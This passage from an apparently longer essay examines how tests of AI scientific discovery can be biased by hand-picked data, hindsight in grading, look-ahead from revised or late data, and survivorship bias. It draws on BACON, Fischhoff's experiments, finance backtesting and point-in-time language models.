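D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is 1 in every row.

The numbers fit so well because Langley and colleagues made them up to fit, as they acknowledged. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, gives the distances Kepler used in 1618. With modern values for the periods, these distances make D³/P² about 1.007 for Mercury and 0.991 for Saturn, so a program working from real data also needs a tolerance for variation. A later version, described in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (1979), had such a tolerance and rediscovered the ideal gas law as well as Kepler's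 law.

Heeffer also objects that the three invented planets fit a different law equally well: P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 6/10. He calls this formula simpler and finds it suspicious that BACON missed it. But a formula with three adjustable coefficients can fit any three planets at different distances, whereas Kepler's law has only one constant. A fourth planet at D = 16 would distinguish the two, since Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the rival formula gives 69. Heeffer's objection to BACON's rules is stronger. The rules multiply and divide, and someone who already knows that the answer is a ratio of powers would naturally choose such rules.

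### Choosing the columns

BACON was given only the two columns that matter. If the table had ten columns, with extra ones such as brightness and the tilt of the orbit, there would be 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs to consider. If the program allowed powers up to the third, each pair would give 14 different products and ratios, or 630 formulas in all.

A computer can check 630 formulas almost instantly, so extra columns alone would not make the task hard. Kepler's difficulty was that nobody had given him a table. An astronomer who put the Earth at the centre would have had no reason to make a column for distance from the Sun. Kepler himself spent years trying to match the orbits to nested geometrical solids and musical intervals. By his own account, he found the law in 1618 after working on Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years.

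Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made this their main criticism of BACON. They argued that making sense of messy data is central to thinking, and that programs that start from hand-coded representations leave it out. In a passage reproduced in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary* of their paper, they accuse BACON's developers of inadvertent "20-20 hindsight" and say the program worked in a world of "hand-picked, pre-structured data".

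The inputs gave away much of the answer in BACON's treatment of refraction. When light passes from air into water, the sine of its angle of arrival divided by the sine of its new angle is constant. Langley and colleagues gave BACON.4 the sines instead of the angles, so it only had to divide. Three of the sines in the input table that Heeffer reproduces are greater than 1, which is impossible, so they can't have been measured.

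Ptolemy's second-century table was the main authority on refraction for centuries. Heeffer found that its angles for air and water fit r = (33n − n²)/4 exactly, where n is the angle of arrival in tens of degrees and r is the angle of refraction in degrees. An arrival angle of 10° gives 8°, and 80° gives 50°. Someone had apparently smoothed the measurements into a regular pattern, so a curve-fitting program given the real historical data would have found the wrong law.

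Simon had partly anticipated the criticism. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he compared finding laws in data to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins "first catch the rabbit", because scientists need suitable data before they can look for a formula. He listed inventing representations as a separate task. Heeffer also quotes BACON's developers, who estimated that finding laws in data might take up only 1 to 10% of a scientist's time. Later, in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, Simon argued that finding a good representation is itself a search, much like the search for a formula, and that major discoveries often have to wait until one is found.

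Chalmers and colleagues thought this search for a representation could not be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, and Simon still disagreed. But Simon conceded that BACON did not do the search, which is what matters for a historical test. If the tester chooses the representation, the system should get no credit for that part of the discovery. When prompting GPT-1900, Hla did something similar in words by picking out the observations that mattered.

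### The same table without its labels

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave Kepler's problem to 14 people, whom Simon later described as college students, and recorded them trying to find a law in two columns of numbers. The numbers were the distances and periods of the planets, but nothing in the table identified them. Four participants found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. Their methods resembled BACON's rules.

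The participants in Qin and Simon's experiment had the right two columns and knew that there was a law to find. Qin and Simon called these conditions "rather similar" to Kepler's and concluded that people of ordinary intelligence can rediscover a law like his under them. The conditions were not very similar, and the experiment is better evidence of how much of the discovery the table gives away.

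If about 29% of students can pass a test, a pass can't be strong evidence of a rare ability. Suppose systems without Kepler's ability pass as often as these students did. Even if systems with it always pass, the likelihood ratio is only about 3.5 (1 / 0.29), so a pass would raise a 20% probability that a system has the ability to only 47%. With 14 participants, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. Testers of language models could run the same check by first giving the task to people or a weak model they wouldn't expect to make the discovery.

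### Rewriting discoveries as puzzles

A tester can also try to remove clues from the wording. In an early abstract for the AInstein project, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues set out to turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms. Their fuller version, *AInstein* (2025), used 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. One language model read each paper's abstract and wrote a problem statement that was supposed to leave out the solution. A second model proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism from itself and another model.

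A judge model then counted a solution as a success if it was feasible and complete, and as a rediscovery if it matched the published one. The best solver, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on over 70% of the problems but rediscovered the published solution on at most 19%.

Mishra and colleagues take the gap between these figures as evidence that the models solved problems instead of recalling answers. The gap does suggest that most of the successes were not simple recall, but recall is most likely in the rediscoveries. The models' cutoffs fell before the conference's submission deadline, yet Mishra and colleagues concede that some of the papers may have been public earlier. If a model was trained on the original paper, a rediscovery may only show that it recognized the problem in new words. With a landmark discovery, the training data certainly includes accounts of the original, so even a 100% success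 rate would not show that the model could have made the discovery.

The problem statement can also contain most of the answer. In one rediscovery, the problem was to build an associative memory for hierarchical data. The solution extended a standard memory model to hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits tree-like structures. Researchers had used that geometry for hierarchies for years, so the word "hierarchical" was a strong clue. Another problem was to speed up AI agents that work step by step. The published solution borrowed speculative execution from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before knowing whether they will need them. Both models tested missed the analogy and proposed ordinary fixes, such as storing earlier results.

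The standard for success was also easy to meet, because nobody built or tested the proposals. In a blind study on papers from the following year's conference, 20 researchers compared the models' solutions with the published ones. Leaving out ties, they judged the model's solution better at solving the problem 73.5% of the time. But a proposal can look more complete than a published method without working as well.

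### Graders who know the answer

A grader who knows the right answer may read it into a vague reply. Suppose a model with a 1911 cutoff writes that attraction "belongs to the space between bodies rather than to the bodies themselves". A modern physicist may take this to mean curved spacetime, but a Victorian physicist who believed an ether filled all space could have written the same sentence.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on this kind of hindsight. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, students read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the outcome. Four other groups each read a final sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one. For a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with about 20 people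 in each group, the average estimates were:

| Outcome | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Hearing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

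Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage on the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who weren't told the outcome rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 on average, on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.78 among those told the British had won and 4.11 among those told the Gurkhas had won. Someone choosing evidence for a discovery test would probably make the same mistake, and a fact that looks essential now may have looked minor at the time.

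Knowing about the problem may not be enough to avoid it. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The average shift was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports a similar weakness in language models prompted to ignore their existing knowledge.

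FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the work, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful one, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The same researchers also repeated a 1977 study of how people judge the results of scientific experiments, which is closer to grading a discovery. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations among 608 people. None of these experiments involved marking answers, so we can still only guess how much hindsight distorts the grading of discoveries.

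### Blind tasks and fixed criteria

The best protection against a revealing task is to have someone write it who does not know the target. Every living physicist knows about relativity, so a tester would have to use problems described by physicists before it was discovered. For example, the tester could give a model the text of Lord Kelvin's 1900 lecture on two "clouds" over physics: the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and a difficulty in the theory of how energy is shared among the moving parts of molecules. But physicists remember this lecture because relativity and quantum theory grew out of similar problems, so choosing it would also rely on hindsight. It would be fairer to use every address on physics given to one scientific society over ten years, including those whose problems led nowhere.

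The evidence should also include observations that were irrelevant or misleading. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict special relativity, and Hugo von Seeliger attributed the drift in Mercury's orbit to dust near the Sun. Physicists in 1911 had to decide what to make of both, though a modern examiner would be tempted to leave them out as mistakes. Fischhoff's results suggest that testers can't trust their own sense of relevance, so they should select the material by a fixed rule, such as including every paper in certain journals.

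Testers should also write down what counts as a pass before seeing any answers, preferably as a number. In 1911, before he had completed general relativity, Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend starlight passing its edge by 0.83 arcseconds. The completed theory roughly doubles this, to 1.7. A model with a 1911 cutoff may have read the first figure, so only the second should count towards a pass. The answer "gravity bends light" should get no credit, because a calculation based on Newton's theory had already given that result a century earlier.

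Fixed criteria also make the score depend less on which judge applies them. When Mishra and colleagues switched the judge from GPT-OSS-120B to a Qwen model, the success rate rose from 74.1% to 84.1% for GPT-OSS-120B's solutions and from 43.8% to 67.0% for Qwen-235B's. The rediscovery rates, which depend on a match with one specific solution, changed by about one percentage point or less. However, a strict criterion may reject a good theory that differs from the historical one.

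The marking criteria have to stay hidden from the system. In a separate test on 2,645 research-planning problems, Mishra and colleagues let the models see the criteria while revising their plans. Scores rose by 23 to 26%, compared with 2 to 4% for the better methods without the criteria. Even a general hint doubled the success rate of one of Zhao and colleagues' models after unlearning.

For the parts of an answer that need human judgement, the tester can mix the model's theory with real rivals from the period, all rewritten in the same style and at the same length, without telling the graders which is the model's. For gravity, the rivals could include Max Abraham's and Gunnar Nordström's theories from 1912 and 1913. If the graders accepted three out of nine rivals as essentially general relativity, a vague answer from an incapable model might also pass a third of the time, and the likelihood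 ratio of a pass could be at most about 3.

This hides who wrote each theory, but the graders still know which one turned out to be right. If the discovery is obscure enough that they don't know, a tester could copy Fischhoff's design and tell each group of graders that a different theory was right. If every group sees its assigned theory in the model's answer, the answer is too vague to count as proposing any of them.

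## How does finance keep revised and late data out of a backtest?

A tester can word the task fairly and mark the answers blind but still give the system facts that nobody had on the as-of date. Finance has long had this problem because its databases usually file a figure under the period it describes, which doesn't show when the figure first became available or whether it has been revised since.

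### Late data

Company accounts are the classic case of late data. Suppose two companies' shares both cost $10 on 31 December, and both companies last reported annual earnings of $1 a share. In March they publish their earnings for the year that ended on 31 December, and their share prices change in response.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Share price on 31 December | $10 | $10 |
| Latest published earnings on that date | $1.00 | $1.00 |
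| Earnings for the year just ended, published in March | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Share price in April | $15 | $6 |

The trading rule is to buy, on 31 December, every share that costs at most ten times its annual earnings. An investor following it would have used the published $1 and bought both shares, gaining 50% on A and losing 40% on B, an average gain of 5%. But the database lists the March figures under 31 December, the last day of the year they describe. A backtest that looks up earnings by that date therefore uses $2.00 and $0.20, buys only A and shows a gain of 50%. Unlike in the earlier example, the columns are aligned and the date in the database is correct, but investors did not learn the figures until March.

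The usual fix is a reporting lag, which treats a company's accounts as unavailable until some months after its financial year ends. In *The Cross-Section of Expected Stock Returns*, Fama and French (1992) used a lag of at least six months, using accounts for financial years ending in one calendar year to explain returns from July of the next. Earlier researchers had often allowed only three months, because American companies had to file their annual reports within 90 days. But on average 19.8% of companies missed that deadline. Of the companies with a December year-end that met it, more than 40% filed on 31 March, and their reports did not become public until April.

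With a six-month lag, the rule in the example would buy A in July, after the jump in price that produced the false profit. But the lag also means that the rule always uses old data. Fama and French used each set of accounts until the following June, when the December figures were 18 months old. They called their gap conservative, and it does exclude some information that investors had at the time.

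A lag doesn't help if the database has changed. A company may correct its accounts years later, and the provider may overwrite the old figure. Or the provider may add a company to the database and fill in several past years at once. *Good News for Value Stocks* deals with filled-in years by ignoring a company's share returns for the first five years in which it appears in COMPUSTAT, a standard database of American company accounts. The data for those years may have been added afterwards, in which case no investor could have traded on it at the time.

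In *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, Banz and Breen (1986) chose portfolios from accounting data twice, once with the standard COMPUSTAT files and once with a database free of look-ahead bias and of the bias from selecting companies after the fact. The returns differed significantly, and the two databases led to different conclusions when Banz and Breen tested a hypothesis about accounting data and share prices. Because the clean database removed both biases together, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from late data alone.

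A point-in-time database is a more thorough fix. It records the period each figure describes and the day the figure became available, and it keeps the old value when a figure is revised. A backtest can then use the earnings known on 31 December instead of the earnings for the year ended 31 December.

### Revised data

Government statistics change even more than company accounts. In January 2009 the US government estimated that national output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. A month later its estimate was 6.2%, and by 2011 it was 8.9%. All three figures are labeled "fourth quarter of 2008". If a tester uses data downloaded today to check whether a forecasting rule would have recognized in early 2009 how severe the recession was, the rule gets a much clearer signal than any forecaster had then.

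In 2001 the economists Dean Croushore and Tom Stark published a data set designed to keep revised and late data out of backtests. It contains a snapshot, or vintage, for every quarter from November 1965. Each vintage holds the main American economic series as an economist would have found them in the middle of that quarter. To test a forecasting method as of 1975, a researcher loads a 1975 vintage, which has the figures for 1960 as they stood in 1975.

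Athanasios Orphanides, an economist at the Federal Reserve, showed in the same year what happens when people judge past decisions with revised data. He used the Taylor rule, a formula for the interest rate a central bank should set:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain. Suppose inflation is 4%, and officials believe that output is 2% below its sustainable level. The rule then gives an interest rate of 6%. If statisticians later decide that output was at its sustainable level, the rule gives 7%, and officials who chose 6% seem to have set the rate too low. Orphanides recalculated the rule's rates for 1987 to 1992 from the figures that Federal Reserve staff had at the time. The results differed considerably from those based on revised data, which more closely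 followed the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. Economists who had used revised data had therefore described the officials' behavior incorrectly.

Even records of past opinions can change, as they did in I/B/E/S, a commercial database of analysts' share recommendations, such as "buy" or "sell". Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009), in *Rewriting History*, compared seven copies of its full history, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. An analyst's advice from 1998 should be the same in every copy, but 1.6% to 21.7% of matched records differed from one copy to another. The highest figure represents 97,582 records. Some recommendations had changed, some records had been added or deleted, and others had lost the analyst's name.

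The changes clustered by the analyst's reputation, the broker's size and status, and how bold the recommendation was. Only someone who had kept an old copy of the data could have noticed them, yet they altered the results of backtests that used the data, including tests of whether trading on recommendations is profitable.

Widespread revisions can have little effect on backtest results. CRSP, the Center for Research in Security Prices, supplies the share returns used in much of academic finance, and in January 2025 it stopped updating the old version of its database. In *Rewriting CRSP's History*, Schwarz, Walter and Weiss (2026) found that the new version changes 9.62% of monthly returns by more than 0.01 percentage points. Nearly all of the changes come from a new assumption about the day investors reinvest their dividends. They rebuilt trading strategies based on 68 company characteristics,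 each in thousands of variants. Average returns moved by only 0.0034 percentage points, and about one result in 200 gained or lost statistical significance.

The two cases differ in whether the revisions are related to what the backtest measures. The CRSP revisions were upward in some months and downward in others, so they cancelled out over decades. The I/B/E/S revisions depended on who had made the recommendation and how bold it was, so more data would not have removed the error.

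Language models add another difficulty because they can mix original and revised data. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past American growth figures. Its answers blended the first published estimate with later revisions, whichever of the two they asked for. It was also unsure when figures had come out, and for a typical past date there was a good chance that it wrongly treated at least one major statistic as already published. When Crane and colleagues changed the prompt to reduce errors in one direction, errors in the other direction increased. A tester who asks such a model to recall what physicists knew in 1911 should expect a similar blend of earlier and later knowledge.

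### A definition for language models

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, carried finance's definition of look-ahead bias over to models whose training text runs past the as-of date. They divide any outcome into two parts:

outcome = best forecast from what was known + ε

Here ε is the part nobody could have foreseen. By definition, ε is uncorrelated with anything known at the time. If a model's forecasts are correlated with ε, the model must have used later information.

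To apply this, a tester needs an event that was clearly unforeseeable. Sarkar and Vafa used the openings of 1,000 earnings calls, in which company managers discuss their results with investors, from September to November 2019. They asked Llama 2, a model trained on text up to 2022 and later fine-tuned, to predict each company's risks for 2020 from these openings, and instructed it to consider only information available up to the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers, compared with 12.2% without the instruction.

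The pandemic also influenced answers that did not name it. Sarkar and Vafa found that 26.6% of the model's risk predictions for 2020 mentioned a pandemic, a disease outbreak or supply chains, compared with 19.7% of its risk predictions for 2019, which it made from calls a year earlier. Companies have always worried about supply chains, so no single mention of them is suspicious, and the leak is visible only when the two years are compared.

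In a second test, the model picked the winners of very close US House elections with 70–80% accuracy. The prompt included candidate biographies from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia whose editors update it after elections, so some of the hindsight may have come from the prompt.

These tests can prove a leak but can't rule one out, as Sarkar and Vafa stress. They are also harder to apply to a discovery like general relativity, which someone might have derived from the physics of 1911, than to an accident like the pandemic. But a discovery comes with details that no reasoning could supply, such as names. The chemist Gilbert Lewis named the light quantum the "photon" in 1926. If a model reasoning as of 1905 used the word in that sense, it would be as clear a sign of leakage as "COVID-19" from a model reasoning as of 2019.

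### One model for every year

Masking and instructions don't remove later knowledge from a model, so several finance researchers have built a series of language models with one vintage per year, the equivalent of Croushore and Stark's data set. To test a forecast for 2015, the researcher uses the model whose training data ends in December 2014.

In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two such series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. They had only 7 billion tokens of good text from before 2000, so they trained the first ChronoBERT on more than 70 passes through it. Each later model starts from the previous year's model and adds the new year's text to its training.

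Songrun He and colleagues tested the models on company news from 2008 to 2023. Each model converts the day's headlines about a company into a list of numbers, and a separate formula, fitted to earlier months, uses those numbers to forecast the next day's share return. A simulated investor buys the tenth of shares with the best forecasts and bets against the tenth with the worst. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation, which is higher when gains are steadier. ChronoBERT's portfolio returned 61.0% a year with a standard deviation of 12.7%, a ratio of 4.80. Llama 3.1, trained on text from the whole period, reached 4.90, a difference that could easily be chance. They conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this task.

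Llama 3.1 has more than 50 times as many parameters as ChronoBERT, so it had an advantage in size as well as hindsight, yet it gained almost nothing. That supports their conclusion, although the kind of distraction Glasserman and Lin described could have hidden a larger bias. The design also left little room for hindsight, because the formula uses the model only to read headlines, not to say what the share did next.

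The gap was larger when He and colleagues asked the models whether a headline was good or bad for the share. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), the question-answering version of ChronoGPT had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two modern models. They infer that at least 54% of the best model's performance (0.95 / 1.76) does not depend on leakage. The rest could come from hindsight or ability. A third modern model scored only 0.38 despite its hindsight, so ability matters a great deal.

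A fairer comparison uses models of the same size and design that differ only in their cutoffs. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and had them classify about 61,000 sets of headlines. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each year's headlines were classified by the model with the previous year's cutoff, and 3.65 when the 2024 model classified all of them. The same change raised the ratio from 3.37 to 3.52 for a larger series of models by Kelly and co-authors. Both gains are evidence of look-ahead bias, though not a large one.

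Yan and colleagues also explain the next day's return using two variables: the earlier model's rating of the headline, and the difference between the 2024 model's rating and the earlier model's. The difference has a strong positive effect, about 0.26% of return per standard deviation, which they attribute to hindsight. But if both models misread some headlines, the effect would be positive even without hindsight, because combining two imperfect ratings predicts returns better than using one. They could check this by replacing the 2024 model with another that predates the headlines. If adding a 2013 model's ratings also improved a 2017 model's forecasts for 2018 headlines, hindsight could not be the reason.

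In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) concluded that avoiding look-ahead takes away "very little" of a model's ability. Their models use up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of web text, with a version for each year from 2013 to 2024. From 2014 to 2020, share portfolios built with the yearly versions did about as well as those built with the final version, whose training data covered the whole period. Portfolios built with the fine-tuned yearly versions did better.

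On general tests, the 2024 version comes close to modern models at everyday common sense but not at school science. It answered 54.4% of the easier science questions and 35.1% of the harder ones, compared with 81.8% and 54.9% for Google's Gemma 3 of similar size. Talkie, which was trained on text from before 1931, scored almost the same as the Kelly and colleagues model on such questions. A 2024 cutoff doesn't exclude modern science, so it can't explain the 2024 version's weakness. That fits Kelly and colleagues' view that the remaining gap is mostly due to scale. A tester with a 1911 cutoff has too little text to close the gap by scaling up.

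The finding that look-ahead bias is modest probably doesn't apply to discovery either. Predicting the next day's return from a headline mostly requires understanding the headline. Few later documents record how one company's share price moved on a particular day, but millions explain general relativity.

### Textbook physics is revised data

Finance's distinction between the date of an event and the date of its record also applies to scientific evidence. Estimates of the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, for example, changed over time. Urbain Le Verrier put the drift at 38 arcseconds per century in 1859, and Simon Newcomb put it at 43 in 1882. When Einstein calculated 43 from his new theory in November 1915, he compared it with an astronomers' figure of 45, give or take 5. A model given the modern value of 42.98 can check a theory to four figures, while the figure Einstein used was uncertain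 by about one part in nine.

The photoelectric problem that Hla gave to GPT-1900 has a more serious date error. His model's training text ends before 1900, but physicists made the relevant observations over nearly thirty years:

| Observation | Published by |
|---|---|
| Ultraviolet light makes sparks jump more easily | Heinrich Hertz, 1887 |
| Ultraviolet light discharges a negatively charged zinc plate | Wilhelm Hallwachs, 1888 |
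| The particles that leave the metal are electrons | J. J. Thomson, 1899 |
| Brighter light does not make the electrons faster | Philipp Lenard, 1902 |
| The electrons' greatest energy rises in a straight line with the light's frequency | Robert Millikan, 1914–16 |

Without Lenard's result there is hardly a puzzle, because a physicist of 1899 had no reason to think that the brightness of light was unrelated to the speed of the electrons it ejects. The tester can legitimately give the model this result by moving the as-of date to 1902 and treating it as new evidence, as Evans proposed for the pandemic. But a physicist of 1902 could also read Planck's 1900 papers on fixed amounts of energy, which were Einstein's starting point and are missing from GPT-1900's training text. The model therefore works from a mixture of vintages that no physicist ever had, which makes its problem harder than Einstein's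 in one respect and easier in another.

The prompt should leave out Millikan's result, because the straight line was Einstein's own prediction from 1905 and listing it among the observations gives away most of the answer. The prompt should include Lenard's explanation. He thought that the electrons were already moving at high speed inside the atoms and that light merely released them, which would explain why brightness made no difference. Modern textbooks usually omit this explanation, so a problem based on them seems to have only one solution.

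### Kaufmann's electrons

Walter Kaufmann got the measurements that seemed to contradict special relativity by sending fast electrons from radium through electric and magnetic fields and recording how far they bent. Physicists expected electrons to become harder to deflect as they approached the speed of light, but their theories disagreed about how much. In Max Abraham's theory, which treats the electron as a rigid sphere, an electron at 90% of the speed of light is about 1.8 times as hard to deflect as a slow one. In the theories of Lorentz and Einstein, it is 2.3 times as hard.

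Kaufmann concluded in 1906 that his measurements were incompatible with Lorentz's and Einstein's theories. Lorentz was ready to give up his theory. Planck reanalysed the data and found that they did not settle the question. In 1908 Alfred Bucherer published measurements that favoured relativity, and many textbooks present these as the confirmation. But a 1938 study found that Bucherer's method could not have settled the question either.

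A tester could present this evidence in three ways:

- The modern version states that an electron's resistance to deflection grows as 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c the speed of light. This is the relativistic formula itself, so the model receives part of the answer as data.
- Leaving Kaufmann out avoids that, but it removes the strongest experimental argument against relativity at the time and makes the theory easier to accept than it was.
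- The version as of late 1906 contains Kaufmann's measurements, his conclusion and Planck's criticism, with no hint of who turned out to be right.

Only the last is fair. These revisions resemble the I/B/E/S changes more than the CRSP ones, because they don't cancel out. Physicists corrected or forgot the results that contradicted relativity and kept the ones that supported it, so a larger set of textbook facts points more strongly to the right answer.

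As in finance, the system should receive the record as it stood on the as-of date, errors included. For each experiment, that means the original figures and margins of error, the author's conclusion, and any criticism already in print. This is easier with old journals than with web pages, because nobody can update a page printed in 1906. A scan of the original volume is point-in-time data as long as its date is right.

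Publication dates may still need a lag. Lorentz's 1904 paper appeared in the proceedings of the Amsterdam academy, and Einstein later said he had not known of it when he wrote his own in 1905. A corpus that runs up to the as-of date gives the model every journal in the world on the day of printing, which no physicist had. Ending the corpus six months or a year earlier would correct for this, but it would also remove some papers that scientists had read, or had heard about in letters and lectures before they were printed.

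Including the errors makes the test harder, and a capable system may fail because it believes Kaufmann. This would not be a sign of poor reasoning, since Lorentz nearly believed him too. The tester can allow for this by marking separately whether the system proposes the theory and whether it prefers that theory to the alternatives. In 1907, Einstein accepted that Abraham's theory fitted Kaufmann's curves better than his own did, but he kept his theory because he thought Abraham's assumptions about the electron were unlikely to be correct when they explained so little else.

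## What does survivorship bias do to a backtest and to a test of discovery?

A tester can give a system the physics of 1911, errors included, and still bias the result by choosing which question to ask. Testers choose general relativity because it succeeded. In finance, studying only the cases that lasted or succeeded is called survivorship bias.

Suppose ten investment funds start the year with the same amount of money. Seven gain 12, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4%. The other three lose 12, 16 and 18%, and their managers close them. Someone who looks up the surviving funds a year later finds an average gain of 8%. The average for all ten is 1%, which is what an investor picking a fund at random in January could have expected. Every figure for the surviving funds is correct and has the right date, so point-in-time data alone would not reveal the error.

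### Funds that closed

To measure survivorship bias, researchers have to follow the funds that disappeared. Elton, Gruber and Blake did this in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1995) by tracking all the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When one fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received. They restated their results in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001). After adjusting for risk, they found that the surviving funds trailed the market by 0.13% a year and the funds that disappeared trailed it by 2.88%. They estimated that leaving out the funds that disappeared inflated average performance by about 0.9 percentage points a year. A bias of that size would make a group of funds appear to beat the market even if, on average, they trailed it by half a point.

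Survivorship bias grows with the length of the sample. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. Using only the survivors inflated annual returns by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples and by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Funds tend to close after several bad years, so a longer sample gives more poor performers time to drop out.

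Survivorship bias can also make luck look like skill, as Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*. Suppose 40 cautious funds always match the market, while 40 bold ones each have an even chance every year of beating it by 10 percentage points or trailing it by 10. A bold fund closes after its first bad year. After two years, about ten bold funds are left, all of which beat the market both times. In a database of surviving funds, every fund that beat the market in the first year did so again in the second. But an investor who bought all 20 or so first-year winners would have seen about half of them trail the market in the second year.

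*The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias* (Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1997) repeated Brown and colleagues' simulation, which used more realistic numbers. The simulation started with 600 funds whose managers were equally skilled and removed the worst 10% each year, leaving 393 after four years. When Hendricks and colleagues split the survivors into a better and a worse half, the better half seemed to stay better. When they used eight groups, the worst group did better the next year than the groups just above it. The worst group contained more of the risky funds, and a risky fund that survived must have done well in its other years. The worst real mutual funds did not recover in this way, which suggests that some of the persistence in real funds was genuine.

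Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out closed funds made real persistence in fund performance look weaker. If funds close only after several bad years, the database loses the repeated losers and keeps those that lost once and recovered. Survival can create false persistence, as Brown and colleagues argued, but it probably does not explain the persistence that researchers observed in mutual funds. The direction of the bias depends on the rule by which cases disappear, and nobody knows that rule for scientific theories.

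### Missing losses and added gains

A database can include a failed company and still leave out its worst loss. Suppose a share falls from $10 to $5, and the exchange then delists it (removes it from trading). If the price record stops there, a backtest treats the investor as having sold at $5. Shumway (1997), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data*, found that the CRSP data lacked final returns for most shares delisted for bankruptcy and other negative reasons since 1962. He used prices from trading outside the exchange to show that the missing losses were large. The delistings were generally surprises, so investors could not have sold in time.

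The standard correction from his work counts a missing final return as −30%, which would take the $5 share to $3.50. For Nasdaq, which lists many small companies, Shumway and Warther (1999) recommended −55% in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data*. They then rechecked the small-firm effect, the finding that shares in small companies earn more than shares in large ones, and after the correction found no evidence that it had ever existed on Nasdaq. Researchers still have to fill in the −30% themselves, because the new CRSP files described by Schwarz and colleagues don't.

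Backfill, the addition of a fund's past results to a database, also makes average returns look too high. Hedge funds, which are private funds for wealthy investors and institutions, report to databases voluntarily. A manager can therefore wait to see how a new fund performs and submit it only if the results are good. The database then adds the good early years. Fung and Hsieh (2000), in *Performance Characteristics of Hedge Funds and Commodity Funds*, estimated that this raised average returns by 1.4 percentage points a year. In *Hedge Funds* (2005), Malkiel and Saha found that backfilled returns were 7.3 percentage points a year higher than returns that were not backfilled. The two estimates are compatible, because a gap of 7.3 points would raise the overall average by about 1.5 points if a fifth of the returns were backfilled.

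Researchers usually correct for backfill by deleting each fund's first 12 or 24 months. Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, found that this reduced the share of backfilled returns by only 18% or 28%, because many funds had backfilled several years. The remaining backfill probably explains why young, small funds had seemed to outperform others. Jorion and Schwarz recommend deleting everything before the date the fund joined the database. If a database doesn't record that date, they estimate it from the funds' identification numbers, which usually follow the order funds joined.

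Even a database advertised as including every failure needs checking. In 2001, Elton and colleagues examined one with "Survivor Bias Free" in its title. It listed closed funds but lacked monthly returns for 51 small funds, 50 of which had merged or closed. They estimated that these gaps inflated average performance by 0.36 percentage points a year, assuming that small failed funds did as badly as large ones. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010), in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns*, found a bias of more than 5% a year in a hedge-fund database that had merged with another and apparently added mainly funds that were still active.

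A backtest also needs the right list of candidates for each date. If a tester tests a trading rule on the year 1990 using the companies in a share index today, the test includes only companies that did well enough to be in the index now. The tester should use the index's members as of 1990, including those that later failed.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In 1846 Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet caused the irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and he calculated where it should be. Johann Galle looked and found Neptune within a degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury, and others spent decades looking for this planet, called Vulcan, which does not exist.

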